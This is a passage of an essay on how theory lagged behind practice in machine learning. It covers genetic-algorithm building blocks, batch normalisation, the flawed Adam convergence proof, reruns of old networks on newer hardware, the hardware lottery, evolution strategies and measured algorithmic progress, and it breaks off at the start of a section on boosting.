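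At first the results seemed to support the hypothesis. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 590 generations over 50 runs with crossover, and 1,022 without it. A hill climber never found the solution in 256,000 evaluations. Then Mitchell and her colleagues removed the bonuses for quarters and halves. They expected the search to slow down without these stepping stones, but it took only 427 generations.

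They concluded that the bonuses made the population lose its variety. A string with a finished quarter earns 32 points, while a string with a single block earns 8. Copies of the first string take over the population within a few generations, and the zeros in its other positions spread with them. Blocks that other strings had found in those positions may disappear, and the search has to find them again. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, because the zeros spread only by being on the same string as something useful.

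The next version, R1, had no bonuses, only 8 points per block. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, ran several methods on it 200 times each. The genetic algorithm took 61,334 evaluations on average, while a hill climber that flips one random bit at a time took 6,179.

Two other hill climbers never succeeded within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute the difference to how the methods treated flips that left the score unchanged. Most flips did so, because a block with seven ones scores no more than a block with none. The two failed methods accepted only improvements and kept getting stuck. The successful one also accepted neutral flips, so it could move randomly through the possible patterns until it completed a block.

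Its expected time is easy to estimate. Suppose there are $N$ blocks of $K$ bits. Each flip gives one block a new pattern, and about one pattern in $2^K$ is all ones, so the first block takes about $2^K$ evaluations. After that, one flip in $N$ lands in the finished block, lowers the score and gets rejected. The second block therefore takes longer by a factor of $N/(N-1)$, and the last by a factor of $N$. The total is

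$$2^K\left(1+\frac{N}{N-1}+\dots+\frac{N}{1}\right) = 2^K N\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right) \approx 2^K N(\ln N+\gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For eight blocks of eight bits, this gives about 5,440 evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues used a more careful figure for a single block, 301.2 instead of 256, because a search that changes one bit at a time often returns to patterns it has already tried. Their total is 6,549, and the measured average lies between the two.

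They also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm to find the most that crossover could achieve. It draws a new random string at every step, so each evaluation tests all eight blocks at once. Whenever it finds a new block, it copies that block into a stored string. It needs about $2^K(\ln N+\gamma)$ evaluations, or 680, which is an eighth of the hill climber's 5,440. Nobody could use this algorithm in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which blocks matter. But it shows that the advantage depends on getting independent samples of every block, and hitchhiking makes the strings in a real population too similar for that.

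The remedies conflict. Selection must be strong enough to keep finished blocks but weak enough to prevent a takeover, and mutation that restores variety also breaks blocks. Mitchell and colleagues tried to balance these effects on a 128-bit problem with small rewards and a population of 500. The genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, but neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

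Hitchhiking was only part of the problem. In *The Royal Road Not Taken*, Howard and Sheppard modelled a genetic algorithm that draws new random bits for every unfinished block in each generation, so zeros cannot hitchhike. It needed about 18,432 evaluations, far fewer than the 64,490 for their ordinary genetic algorithm but still three times the hill climber's figure. When they also removed the random sampling errors of a finite population, the estimate fell to 3,896.

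A real genetic algorithm can reduce both problems with a larger population, but every additional string requires another evaluation in each generation. The best compromise in their tests was a population of about 500, which needed 33,041 evaluations. A machine that could score 500 strings at once would finish these in about 66 rounds, while the hill climber has to make its 6,000 or so evaluations one after another. The genetic algorithm therefore needs more computation in total, but it could finish sooner with enough processors.

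The Royal Road experiments refute the expectation that a genetic algorithm will beat simpler methods whenever a problem contains short, fit building blocks. They don't show that crossover is useless, since it nearly halved the number of generations in the 1992 runs.

### Crossover with a random partner

The usual way to test crossover is to switch it off and see whether the algorithm gets worse. But crossover both exchanges material between good solutions and makes large changes to a string, so losing either effect could explain a worse result.

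In his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), Terry Jones tested whether crossover helps by combining useful material from different parents or only by making large random changes. His "headless chicken" test keeps the crossover step but replaces one parent with a new random string. The child still differs from the remaining parent in many places, but it can't inherit anything useful from the rest of the population. If the algorithm does just as well, crossover was only acting as a large mutation. Jones argued in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* that, in that case, a user might do as well or better with large mutations and no population.

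On some problems, crossover with a random partner did at least as well as crossover with a real one. Angeline (1997), in *Subtree Crossover*, repeated the test in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs and uses crossover to swap branches between them. He tried two kinds of random partner, and both performed as well as ordinary crossover or better. He concluded that the building block hypothesis did not describe how crossover worked in genetic programming.

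In *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011), by contrast, real crossover beat the random-partner version on both benchmark tasks. The networks were of a simple kind that Turing described in 1948, and the crossover operator was designed for them. Whether crossover passes on useful material therefore seems to depend on the problem and the implementation.

*A natural approach to studying schema processing* (2017) counted how many of the building blocks in a generation came from combining blocks in the previous one. Only about 25 to 35 per cent did. The share was similar for crossover with one to nine cuts and for uniform crossover, which many people had expected to be worse. Algorithms that combined more blocks found the solution sooner, but they also needed other ways of producing new blocks.

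Richard Watson argued, in response to the Royal Road results, that their blocks were too independent. A hill climber can finish one block without considering the others, so it doesn't need crossover. In *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem*, he studied a problem that rewards neighbouring bits for being equal, first in pairs, then in groups of four, then eight and so on. In an eight-bit version, 00001111 earns every reward except the last. Mutation can improve it only by flipping four bits at once, and any smaller change lowers the score. Crossing it with 11110000 in the middle gives 00000000 and 11111111, which both get the maximum score.

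The number of such traps for mutation grows exponentially with the length of the string, but a genetic algorithm with ordinary two-point crossover can solve the problem as long as it keeps its population diverse. Crossover may fail if all the strings agree at even one position. Watson and his colleagues designed the problem to be easy for crossover and hard for mutation, so it shows that Holland's idea can work on blocks that depend on each other, but not that engineers often meet such problems.

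Crossover can also help without assembling large blocks. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) proves that on OneMax, a broad class of genetic algorithms with uniform crossover is at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm that uses only standard mutation, apart from small terms. A mutation may correct one bit and spoil another, which leaves the score unchanged. Crossover with a similar string can then repair the spoiled bit and keep the correction.

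### Networks that fit random labels

Many people used to explain why neural networks generalise by saying that something prevented them from memorising their training examples. It could be the architecture, which might not be flexible enough to fit arbitrary answers, or regularisation, the measures builders add to discourage overfitting, such as weight decay.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested both ideas in a 2017 paper. They took the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 and gave each a random label from the ten classes, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". There was nothing left to learn that could help with new photographs. One of their networks, with about 1.6 million weights, still learned all 50,000 labels. On new photographs it was right about 10 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing.

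This result required no change to the training settings, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. Networks could also fit labels attached to pictures of random noise. With true labels and no regularisation, the same network classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly. Weight decay and randomly cropped training pictures raised this to 89 per cent. Regularisation therefore helped somewhat, but the network generalised well without it.

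In the experiment, the good network and the useless one had the same architecture, number of weights and training rule, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. An explanation also has to refer to the data or to the particular network that training produced. The compression bounds that Wilson favours meet this requirement, because a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed to a small file.

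Zhang and colleagues also examined a possible replacement explanation, that the exact fit with the smallest weights, which gradient descent tends to find in linear models, might be the one that generalises. On a standard set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images halved the error on new digits but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390. The size of the weights alone therefore did not predict which model would do better, though a preference for small weights may still be part of the explanation.

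Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in the same year that networks trained on real data learn simple patterns first. Random labels have no such patterns to learn, so the random-label experiment shows what a network can do when it has no alternative, but it doesn't establish that networks memorise real photographs in the same way.

### Batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. For each unit, the method subtracts the average signal over the current batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. If a unit produces 3, 5 and 7 for three examples, the normalised signals are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then applies a scale and an offset, which it learns along with its other weights. In one of their experiments, an image network with batch normalisation matched the original network's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the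 training steps.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy said batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift". When the early layers change, the signals reaching the later layers change too, so each later layer has to keep adjusting to new inputs. Normalising the signals should keep those inputs stable. The explanation was easy to understand, and many people repeated it.

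In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They trained an image network with batch normalisation but added random noise straight after each normalisation step. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the later layers received less stable inputs than in a network with no normalisation. If stable inputs were the reason for the benefit, it should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the one without it.

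The experimenters also measured the shift by calculating the slope of the loss for one layer, updating the layers before it, and calculating the slope again. A large difference would mean that the updates to the earlier layers had changed the adjustment this layer needed. Networks with batch normalisation often showed as much of this shift as networks without it, and sometimes more.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that its slope changes less from one point to the next and larger steps are safe. They supported this with measurements and with theorems about a simplified setting. But Cohen and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation also reach the edge of stability, so the smoothness explanation is probably incomplete. The older explanation remains in serious doubt. People building image networks kept using batch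 normalisation throughout.

### A faulty proof for Adam

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced the Adam method in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. Adam gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $v$ of the squared slopes and divides each step by the square root of that average. Leaving out momentum, which also averages the slopes themselves, the rule for a weight $w$ with slope $g$ is

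$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how long old slopes influence the average. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in Adam's convergence proof. The proof relied on a weight's step size never increasing, but in Adam it can increase as a large slope's influence on the average fades.

They showed that this can send Adam to the wrong answer even on a simple problem. Suppose $w$ must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The slopes add up to 1 over each cycle, so the best value is −1. Plain gradient descent moves $w$ by $-3\eta$, $+\eta$ and $+\eta$, a net change of $-\eta$ per cycle in the right direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, Adam's $v$ depends mostly on the latest slope. The large slope raises $v$ at once, so the first step is only about $-1.05\eta$.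 The small slopes then bring $v$ down quickly, so the next two steps are about $+0.76\eta$ and $+0.97\eta$. The weight rises by about $0.68\eta$ per cycle and ends up at 1, the worst possible value.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected method, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average seen so far. It has a valid guarantee on convex problems, but most practitioners stayed with Adam. They had adopted Adam because it trained their networks well, and training those networks wasn't a convex problem.

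Later theory gave their choice some support. With the common setting of $\beta = 0.999$, the large slope stays in Adam's running average for hundreds of cycles, and Adam moves in the right direction on the problem above. Reddi and colleagues had proved that Adam still fails on some other problem at such settings. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues pointed out that practitioners start with a problem and then choose the settings. They proved that for a given problem, Adam gets close to a point where the slope is zero if $\beta$ is large enough. Both results are correct, because the earlier one picks the problem after the settings are fixed.

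### Why Adam beats gradient descent on language models

Adam usually trains language models much better than plain gradient descent, and a proof that it converges would not explain why. One popular explanation was noise. Each batch gives only an estimate of the true slope, and in language models some of these estimates are extremely far off. Gradient descent takes a huge step in response, while Adam limits the size of the step.

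In 2023, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues tested whether Adam's advantage came from handling sampling noise better. They made the batches larger, up to the entire training set, which eliminates that noise, and Adam's advantage grew instead of shrinking. With large batches, a method using only the sign of each slope, together with momentum, performed nearly as well as Adam. This suggested that Adam helps mainly by evening out step sizes.

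In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues next proposed that Adam does better than gradient descent on text because it learns rare words faster. Suppose one word makes up 5 per cent of a text and another occurs once in a million words. Averaged over the whole text, the slope for the rare word's weights is about 50,000 times smaller, so gradient descent learns that word very slowly. Adam divides each weight's slope by its typical size, which removes much of this difference. Kunstner and colleagues created a similar imbalance in image data by making some classes very rare, and gradient descent fell behind Adam there too.

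In 2025 Teodora Srećković and colleagues carefully tuned Adam and gradient descent with momentum, varying the batch size, the momentum and the limits on very large steps. With small batches, gradient descent with momentum did about as well as Adam. Rare words are just as rare when the batches are small, so their rarity can't be the whole reason for the gap between the two methods. Srećković and colleagues raise the same difficulty for explanations based on how the curvature of the loss varies between directions or between parts of the network.

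Also in 2025, Martin Marek and colleagues found that with small enough batches, even gradient descent without momentum could train language models stably. Rare words may still contribute to Adam's advantage over gradient descent, but an explanation now has to include the batch size. Adam remains useful because large training runs use big batches to keep thousands of processors busy, so its advantage may be partly due to the hardware.

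### When the theory is wrong and the method works

The papers that introduced batch normalisation and Adam each included a theory of the method, but like the building block hypothesis, these theories were mistaken or claimed too much. Users had little reason to notice because the methods worked.

Explanations that later fail make theory lag harder to measure. Adam's convergence guarantee seemed to have a lag of zero until 2018, but its proof was faulty, and the lag is eight years if we count the 2022 result instead. The explanation of batch normalisation also seemed to have a lag of zero for three years, until the question reopened. Some explanations accepted today may fail in the same way, so a current list of lags probably understates them.

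A mistaken explanation can still help somebody invent a method. Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalisation to reduce internal covariate shift, and they might not have tried it without that theory, so their work wasn't pure trial and error.

The refutations also differ in strength. A single counterexample, even an artificial one, disproves a theorem, so the case against Adam's original proof is conclusive. An artificial problem is weaker evidence against a claim about what usually happens in practice. Mitchell and Forrest acknowledged that R1 was not realistic, and argued that researchers had to understand simple cases before they could understand how genetic algorithms work in general. That approach is reasonable, but an engineer still has no easy way to tell whether her problem is more like R1 or Watson's. Jones's test is more useful to her because she can run it on her own problem.

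Experiments on neural networks can use real photographs and text, but they are also limited in size. A fair comparison of Adam and gradient descent requires many training runs, since each method needs its own settings at each batch size. That many runs are practical only on models much smaller than the ones companies sell, and an explanation that passes these tests may still fail on larger models.

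## Old methods run on newer hardware

Backpropagation took 10 years to reach practical size, and genetic algorithms took 16. Rerunning old programs on faster machines can help show how much of the delay was due to slow computers. The opposite test keeps the old program's size and data but adds newer techniques. Few people have run either test cleanly.

### A digit reader from 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read digits from American envelopes. LeCun had moved to Bell Labs the year before, after a year with Hinton in Toronto, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so it could detect a stroke anywhere. It had 9,760 weights and learned from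 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0 per cent of 2,007 test digits.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection. He also guessed a few details that the 1989 paper left unclear. His copy got 4.1 per cent of the test digits wrong, and the different images may explain why this differs from the original error rate.

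The faster machine barely improved accuracy, because the same program gives much the same answer in less time. Faster hardware improves results if researchers use the saved time for more data, a larger network or more experiments.

Karpathy then kept the network the same size and added techniques from the following 33 years. A different loss and a variant of Adam cut the error to 3.6 per cent, and shifting the training images by up to one pixel cut it to 2.2 per cent. The last improvement came from dropout, which switches off random units during training, and from units that replace negative values with zero. Those units made no substantial difference without dropout. Separately, he trained the 1989 method on about seven times as many images.

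| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1989 method and amount of data | 4.09% |
| Modern techniques, same amount of data | 1.59% |
| 1989 method, 50,000 images | 2.74% |
| Modern techniques and 50,000 images | 1.25% |

Modern techniques alone divided the error by 2.6, and extra data alone divided it by 1.5. Together they divided it by 3.3, less than the 3.8 expected if the gains were independent. The gains overlap partly because shifting an image, one of the modern techniques, is an easy way to make another training example.

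Both improvements would have required much more training time on 1989 hardware. The modern techniques needed almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the Sun. The run with more data went through 50,000 images 100 times, which makes 5 million training steps, compared with about 168,000 originally. That would have taken three months on the Sun. Extra data lengthens training but, as Karpathy points out, not the time a trained network needs to read a digit. Trying 30 variants of the original run takes 45 minutes on his laptop and would have taken 90 days on the Sun, so slow computers probably also delayed the discovery of better techniques.

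An exact rerun could not have reached zero error because some digits in the data were ambiguous or mislabeled, as Le Cun, Boser and colleagues mention in a companion paper.

### Plain backpropagation on graphics cards

By 2010 many researchers thought that plain backpropagation could not train networks with many layers. The gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through the network. If each layer halves them, only about 0.2 per cent is left after nine layers, so the weights in the early layers hardly change. Researchers avoided the problem by sharing weights, as in the 1989 network, or by training one layer at a time before training the whole network.

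Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain deep networks failed or just needed more training. They trained five, with two to nine hidden layers, on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip sold mainly for video games. A GPU performs many simple calculations at once, and training a network consists mostly of such calculations, so the GPU ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The largest network had 12.11 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours and got 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits wrong, an error of 0.35 per cent. The best previously published results, 0.39 and 0.40 per cent, came from more complicated methods.

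That training run would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least another 20 times slower when researchers first tested such networks on MNIST in the late 1990s, so the same run would have taken more than ten years then. The team used no momentum, drew the starting weights from a simple random range, and took their units from a 1998 paper. This is probably the best evidence that slow hardware had limited an old training method.

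But the experiment tested more than hardware. At the start of every pass, the program rotated, stretched and warped all the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The warping, which imitates tremors in the hand, came from a 2003 paper. The GPU's programmability also mattered. Until 2007, programmers had to express a neural network's calculations as graphics operations to run it on a GPU.

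The plain network also won by only four digits in 10,000. That is less than the variation expected by chance between test sets, since the standard deviation of such an error count is about six. The network therefore matched the more sophisticated methods but did not clearly beat them. Those methods had reached nearly the same accuracy on slower machines, so on this task better technique could make up for less computing power. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reported a speed-up of more than 50 times and better results from committees of several networks than from any earlier method.

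### ImageNet in 2012

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was also convolutional, with about 6,000 times as many weights as the 1989 digit reader. It trained for five to six days on two GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs* reports an error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, where an error meant that the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but even a single network had an error of about 18 per cent.

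Another popular explanation for the late success of neural networks, besides hardware, is the arrival of large labelled datasets. ImageNet's builders collected pictures from the web and paid people online to label them, which would have been very hard in 1989. The data may explain why a network as large as AlexNet could win the ImageNet contest at all. Even with 1.2 million contest images, the network overfitted badly unless its designers cropped and mirrored the pictures to get more examples. But the dataset doesn't explain why AlexNet won by so much, because the runner-up had the same images.

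The other main rival explanation is better techniques. Krizhevsky et al., in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, credit efficient GPU code, dropout, and units that replace negative values with zero. In their test on a smaller image network, these units reached a given training error six times as fast as the older S-shaped ones. At that ratio, AlexNet would have needed about a month with the older units, and more than a year on one ordinary processor, using the fortyfold difference from 2010. These figures are rough, but a patient team could have waited a month, while a year for every attempt would have made trial and error almost impossible.

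Better initialisation, meaning a better choice of starting weights, can't explain AlexNet's success. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule for choosing starting weights so that signals neither fade nor explode from layer to layer, but AlexNet's designers used a simpler random choice. Initialisation mattered more as networks got deeper. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues used a new rule to train a 30-layer network that stopped learning under the 2010 rule.

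Later techniques make the hardware explanation look weaker. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. If training time fell in proportion, the original 11 days of GPU time would shrink to six hours on one such GPU, or about ten days on an ordinary processor. Someone with 2019 techniques and the ImageNet pictures might therefore have matched AlexNet without GPUs. The network needed them in 2012 partly because nobody knew how to train it with less computation, and people found the more efficient methods by running experiments on GPUs.

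### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that had to wait for suitable hardware. Ordinary processors work through instructions largely in sequence and lose time moving numbers to and from memory, whereas networks need huge matrix multiplications that a GPU can do in parallel. She notes that a 2012 system used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, while one from the next year did the same job with two cores and four GPUs. She also blames software. Until the mid-1990s, AI students mostly learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program.

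LeCun and his colleagues trained a network with multiple layers on ordinary processors in 1989, so Hooker overstates her case when she writes that this simply wasn't possible, though she is right about large networks. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, also thinks the available hardware and software tools greatly influenced progress in neural networks. This dependence began early. LeCun recalls in his slides that the weights in Rosenblatt's perceptron were motor-driven resistors.

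Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, a design that should cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimized for matrix multiplication. If they disappoint, the cause could be the idea or the chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chips now suit the Transformer, the usual design for these models, and this may hold back text diffusion, an alternative that refines a whole passage at once.

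Researchers can have some influence over which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. If manufacturers respond to algorithms in this way, a method may run well on current chips partly because its earlier success influenced how those chips were designed.

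Evolutionary algorithms are a problem for a strong version of the lottery argument. They suit parallel computers extremely well, as Schwefel recognised in the 1970s. Such computers eventually became cheap, but gradient descent became the usual way to train neural networks. A good fit with the hardware was probably not enough because one backward pass gives a slope for every weight, while scoring a mutated network gives only a single number.

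### Genetic programming on five machines

John Koza, who studied under Holland, spent years evolving computer programs and electrical circuits. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) lists what his group achieved on five computer systems. He calls a result human-competitive if it meets one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or improving on a long series of human solutions.

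| System | Years | Relative speed | Human-competitive results | What the group evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Twentieth-century patented inventions |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits complete with physical layout |
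| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Twenty-first-century patented inventions |

The group then ran the last machine for 28.8 days instead of the usual 3.4, and produced two new inventions that earned a US patent. Popular Science (2006) reported that designs took between a day and a month to evolve and that the electricity bill was more than $3,000 a month.

Koza calls the match between speed and difficulty broad, and warns that processor cycles on different machines aren't strictly comparable. Most of the computing time went into simulating the candidate designs rather than running the evolutionary algorithm. More seriously, the software improved along with the machines, and the group chose the tasks. His table has no run of the 1987 program on the machine from 2000. The number of results doesn't rise steadily with speed either. The Alpha was seven times as fast as the Parsytec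 but produced two results, while the Parsytec produced 12.

Speed alone could not have let the method solve much larger problems. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings to check, so a machine 13,900 times as fast extends an exhaustive search by fewer than 14 bits. Encoding a circuit takes far more bits than that, so the method must have exploited some structure in the problems. Faster machines probably helped by letting a search that already worked on small problems use larger populations and slower simulators.

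### Evolution with thousands of processors

A cleaner hardware test came in 2017, when Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train neural networks. Their method makes $n$ copies of the network, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each copy, and gives each copy a score $F_i$ for its performance. It then updates the original weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

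where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Noise that led to a high score therefore has more influence on the new weights. Each processor can regenerate the others' noise from a shared list of random numbers, so the processors only have to exchange scores.

The method taught a simulated human figure to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440. With 80 times as many cores and no other change to the method, training was about 66 times as fast. Technique still mattered, because the method proved brittle on Atari video games without a variant of batch normalisation. It also needed three to ten times as much playing experience as the gradient-based method it was compared with.

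Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber tried a genetic algorithm on Atari games in the same year. It evolved networks with more than four million weights and competed well with gradient-based methods on several games. They left out crossover, so strictly it was a simpler evolutionary algorithm. Random search also did surprisingly well on some games, which suggests that the algorithm succeeded partly because those games were easier than people had thought. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved only the structure of image networks and trained the weights with gradient descent. A single evolved network reached 94.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

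In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights. They reported better results than standard reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per step. This is surprising because in a space of 8 billion dimensions, a random direction typically has only about one part in 90,000 of its length along the steepest slope, so 30 random directions should reveal very little about that slope. Presumably a trained language model has many nearby settings of its weights that improve a given skill. If so, the evolution strategy worked partly because gradient descent had already trained the model.

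In 2025 Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues adapted evolution strategies to GPUs. Random noise for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs normally requires almost 17 million numbers per copy. They built it from 8,192, in two lists of 4,096, and reported that training ran about 100 times as fast when the model had a billion weights and the population was large. Evolution strategies needed this redesign before they could use GPUs well, as one would expect from Hooker's argument. The method may also have drawbacks that its early tests did not reveal. In 2026 Immanuel Abdi and colleagues found that it came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning but made models forget more of their earlier abilities.

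AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves computer programs, as Koza did. It stores programs with their scores, shows some of them to a language model and asks for changes. Another program scores the results, and the good ones go back into the store. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. To test the evolutionary part, its designers asked the language model to improve the same starting program repeatedly, without building on earlier improvements. The results were worse, and they were also worse with a smaller language model.

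AlphaEvolve depended on faster computers because training a language model takes enormous computing power. Most of that power goes into improving the mutations rather than producing more of them. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of suggestions from the language model, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system of the same kind, needed millions. Running Koza's program in a modern data centre would therefore be a different experiment, because it would produce more mutations without making them better.

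### Algorithms that need large computers

Rerunning single programs can't show how much of the progress came from hardware, so some researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress directly. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to match an old one, they count that as a 10-fold gain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That would make algorithms far more important than chips, which become about 32 times as fast in ten years if their speed doubles every two years.

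Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small Transformers and removed newer components one at a time, including the activation function, the optimiser and the normalisation. Most contributed less than a twofold gain. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design, predicted a total of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped, as they did with Karpathy's digits.

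Gundlach and colleagues next compared the Transformer at different scales with the LSTM, an older network that processes text one word at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high loss, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for an early Transformer. Another factor of 3.7 came from a better rule for dividing computation between the size of the network and the amount of text. The old rule, from 2020, was misleading partly because its designers had measured only small models. With smaller improvements included, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 3,360-fold. They attribute 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the new rule, which both bring larger gains at larger scales.

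This extrapolates a long way from networks with at most 29 million weights. A gain that starts at 8 and doubles with every tenfold increase in computation would reach 512 after six such increases, but only 91 if it grew by a factor of 1.5 each time. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to such differences, and those totals still fall short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

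The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. By one calculation, a modern Transformer with a component worth a constant factor of 2 seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, because larger budgets widen the gap between them. Compared with a Transformer that lacks the component, it shows no improvement from year to year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the rival explanation that most of the progress came from better data. They trained model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, in every combination, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer designs 3.7, and the two gains were mostly independent. All the designs were Transformers, so the comparison doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

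Small models have limited capacity, so careful selection of text may help them more than it helps large ones. Patel and Han also think that the main value of newer designs was to keep large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure. Better data also depends partly on computing power, because some developers now train a separate model to choose the most useful web pages. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates in this area are very uncertain, and relaxing some assumptions can change them by nearly a factor of ten.

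### Dividing the credit

Rerunning an old method on a given machine can show whether it could have reached a particular result there. It can't divide the credit between hardware and technique in fixed shares when each makes the other more valuable. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a gain of about 8 with a small amount of compute and perhaps 352 with a large amount. Most of the credit therefore goes to whichever comes second, the switch or the added compute.

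Choosing what to rerun introduces another bias. Karpathy and Cireşan both tested backpropagation, which people already had good reasons to take seriously. To find out how often a neglected idea needed only more computing power, somebody would also have to rerun methods that lost out to others, with larger populations, more data and properly tuned settings. The tuning may be the hardest part to make fair. Researchers had spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that a thorough search for better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the two.

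## Cases where theory came first, in AI and in other technologies

Genetic algorithms and neural networks made people think theory comes late in AI, so they can't also be a test of that idea. Boosting, support vector machines and diffusion models are a fairer test because all three grew out of mathematics.

### Boosting

Boosting combines many poor classifiers into a good one. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether any learner that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one as accurate as you like. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it can. This was surprising because Kearns had argued convincingly against the obvious method of running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, which can't correct mistakes that every run makes.

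Schapire's method changes the examples between runs. It trains one classifier normally, then trains another on a mixture in which the first is right only half the time. A third learns from examples on which the other two disagree, and the three then vote. If each has an error rate of at most $a$ on the examples it was given, the vote has an error rate of at most

$$3a^2 - 2a^3.$$

A vote of three classifiers reduces an error rate of 40 per cent to 35.2 per cent. Each of the three can itself be a vote of three, and six levels of this reduce the error to 0.24 per cent, using up to 729 classifiers. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the weak learner does better than guessing on every mixture of examples it might receive.

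In 1995 Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced a more practical method, AdaBoost. It gives each training example a weight, raises the weights of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, and trains the next classifier on the reweighted set. Schapire (2001), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, gives a bound on the training error after $T$ rounds:

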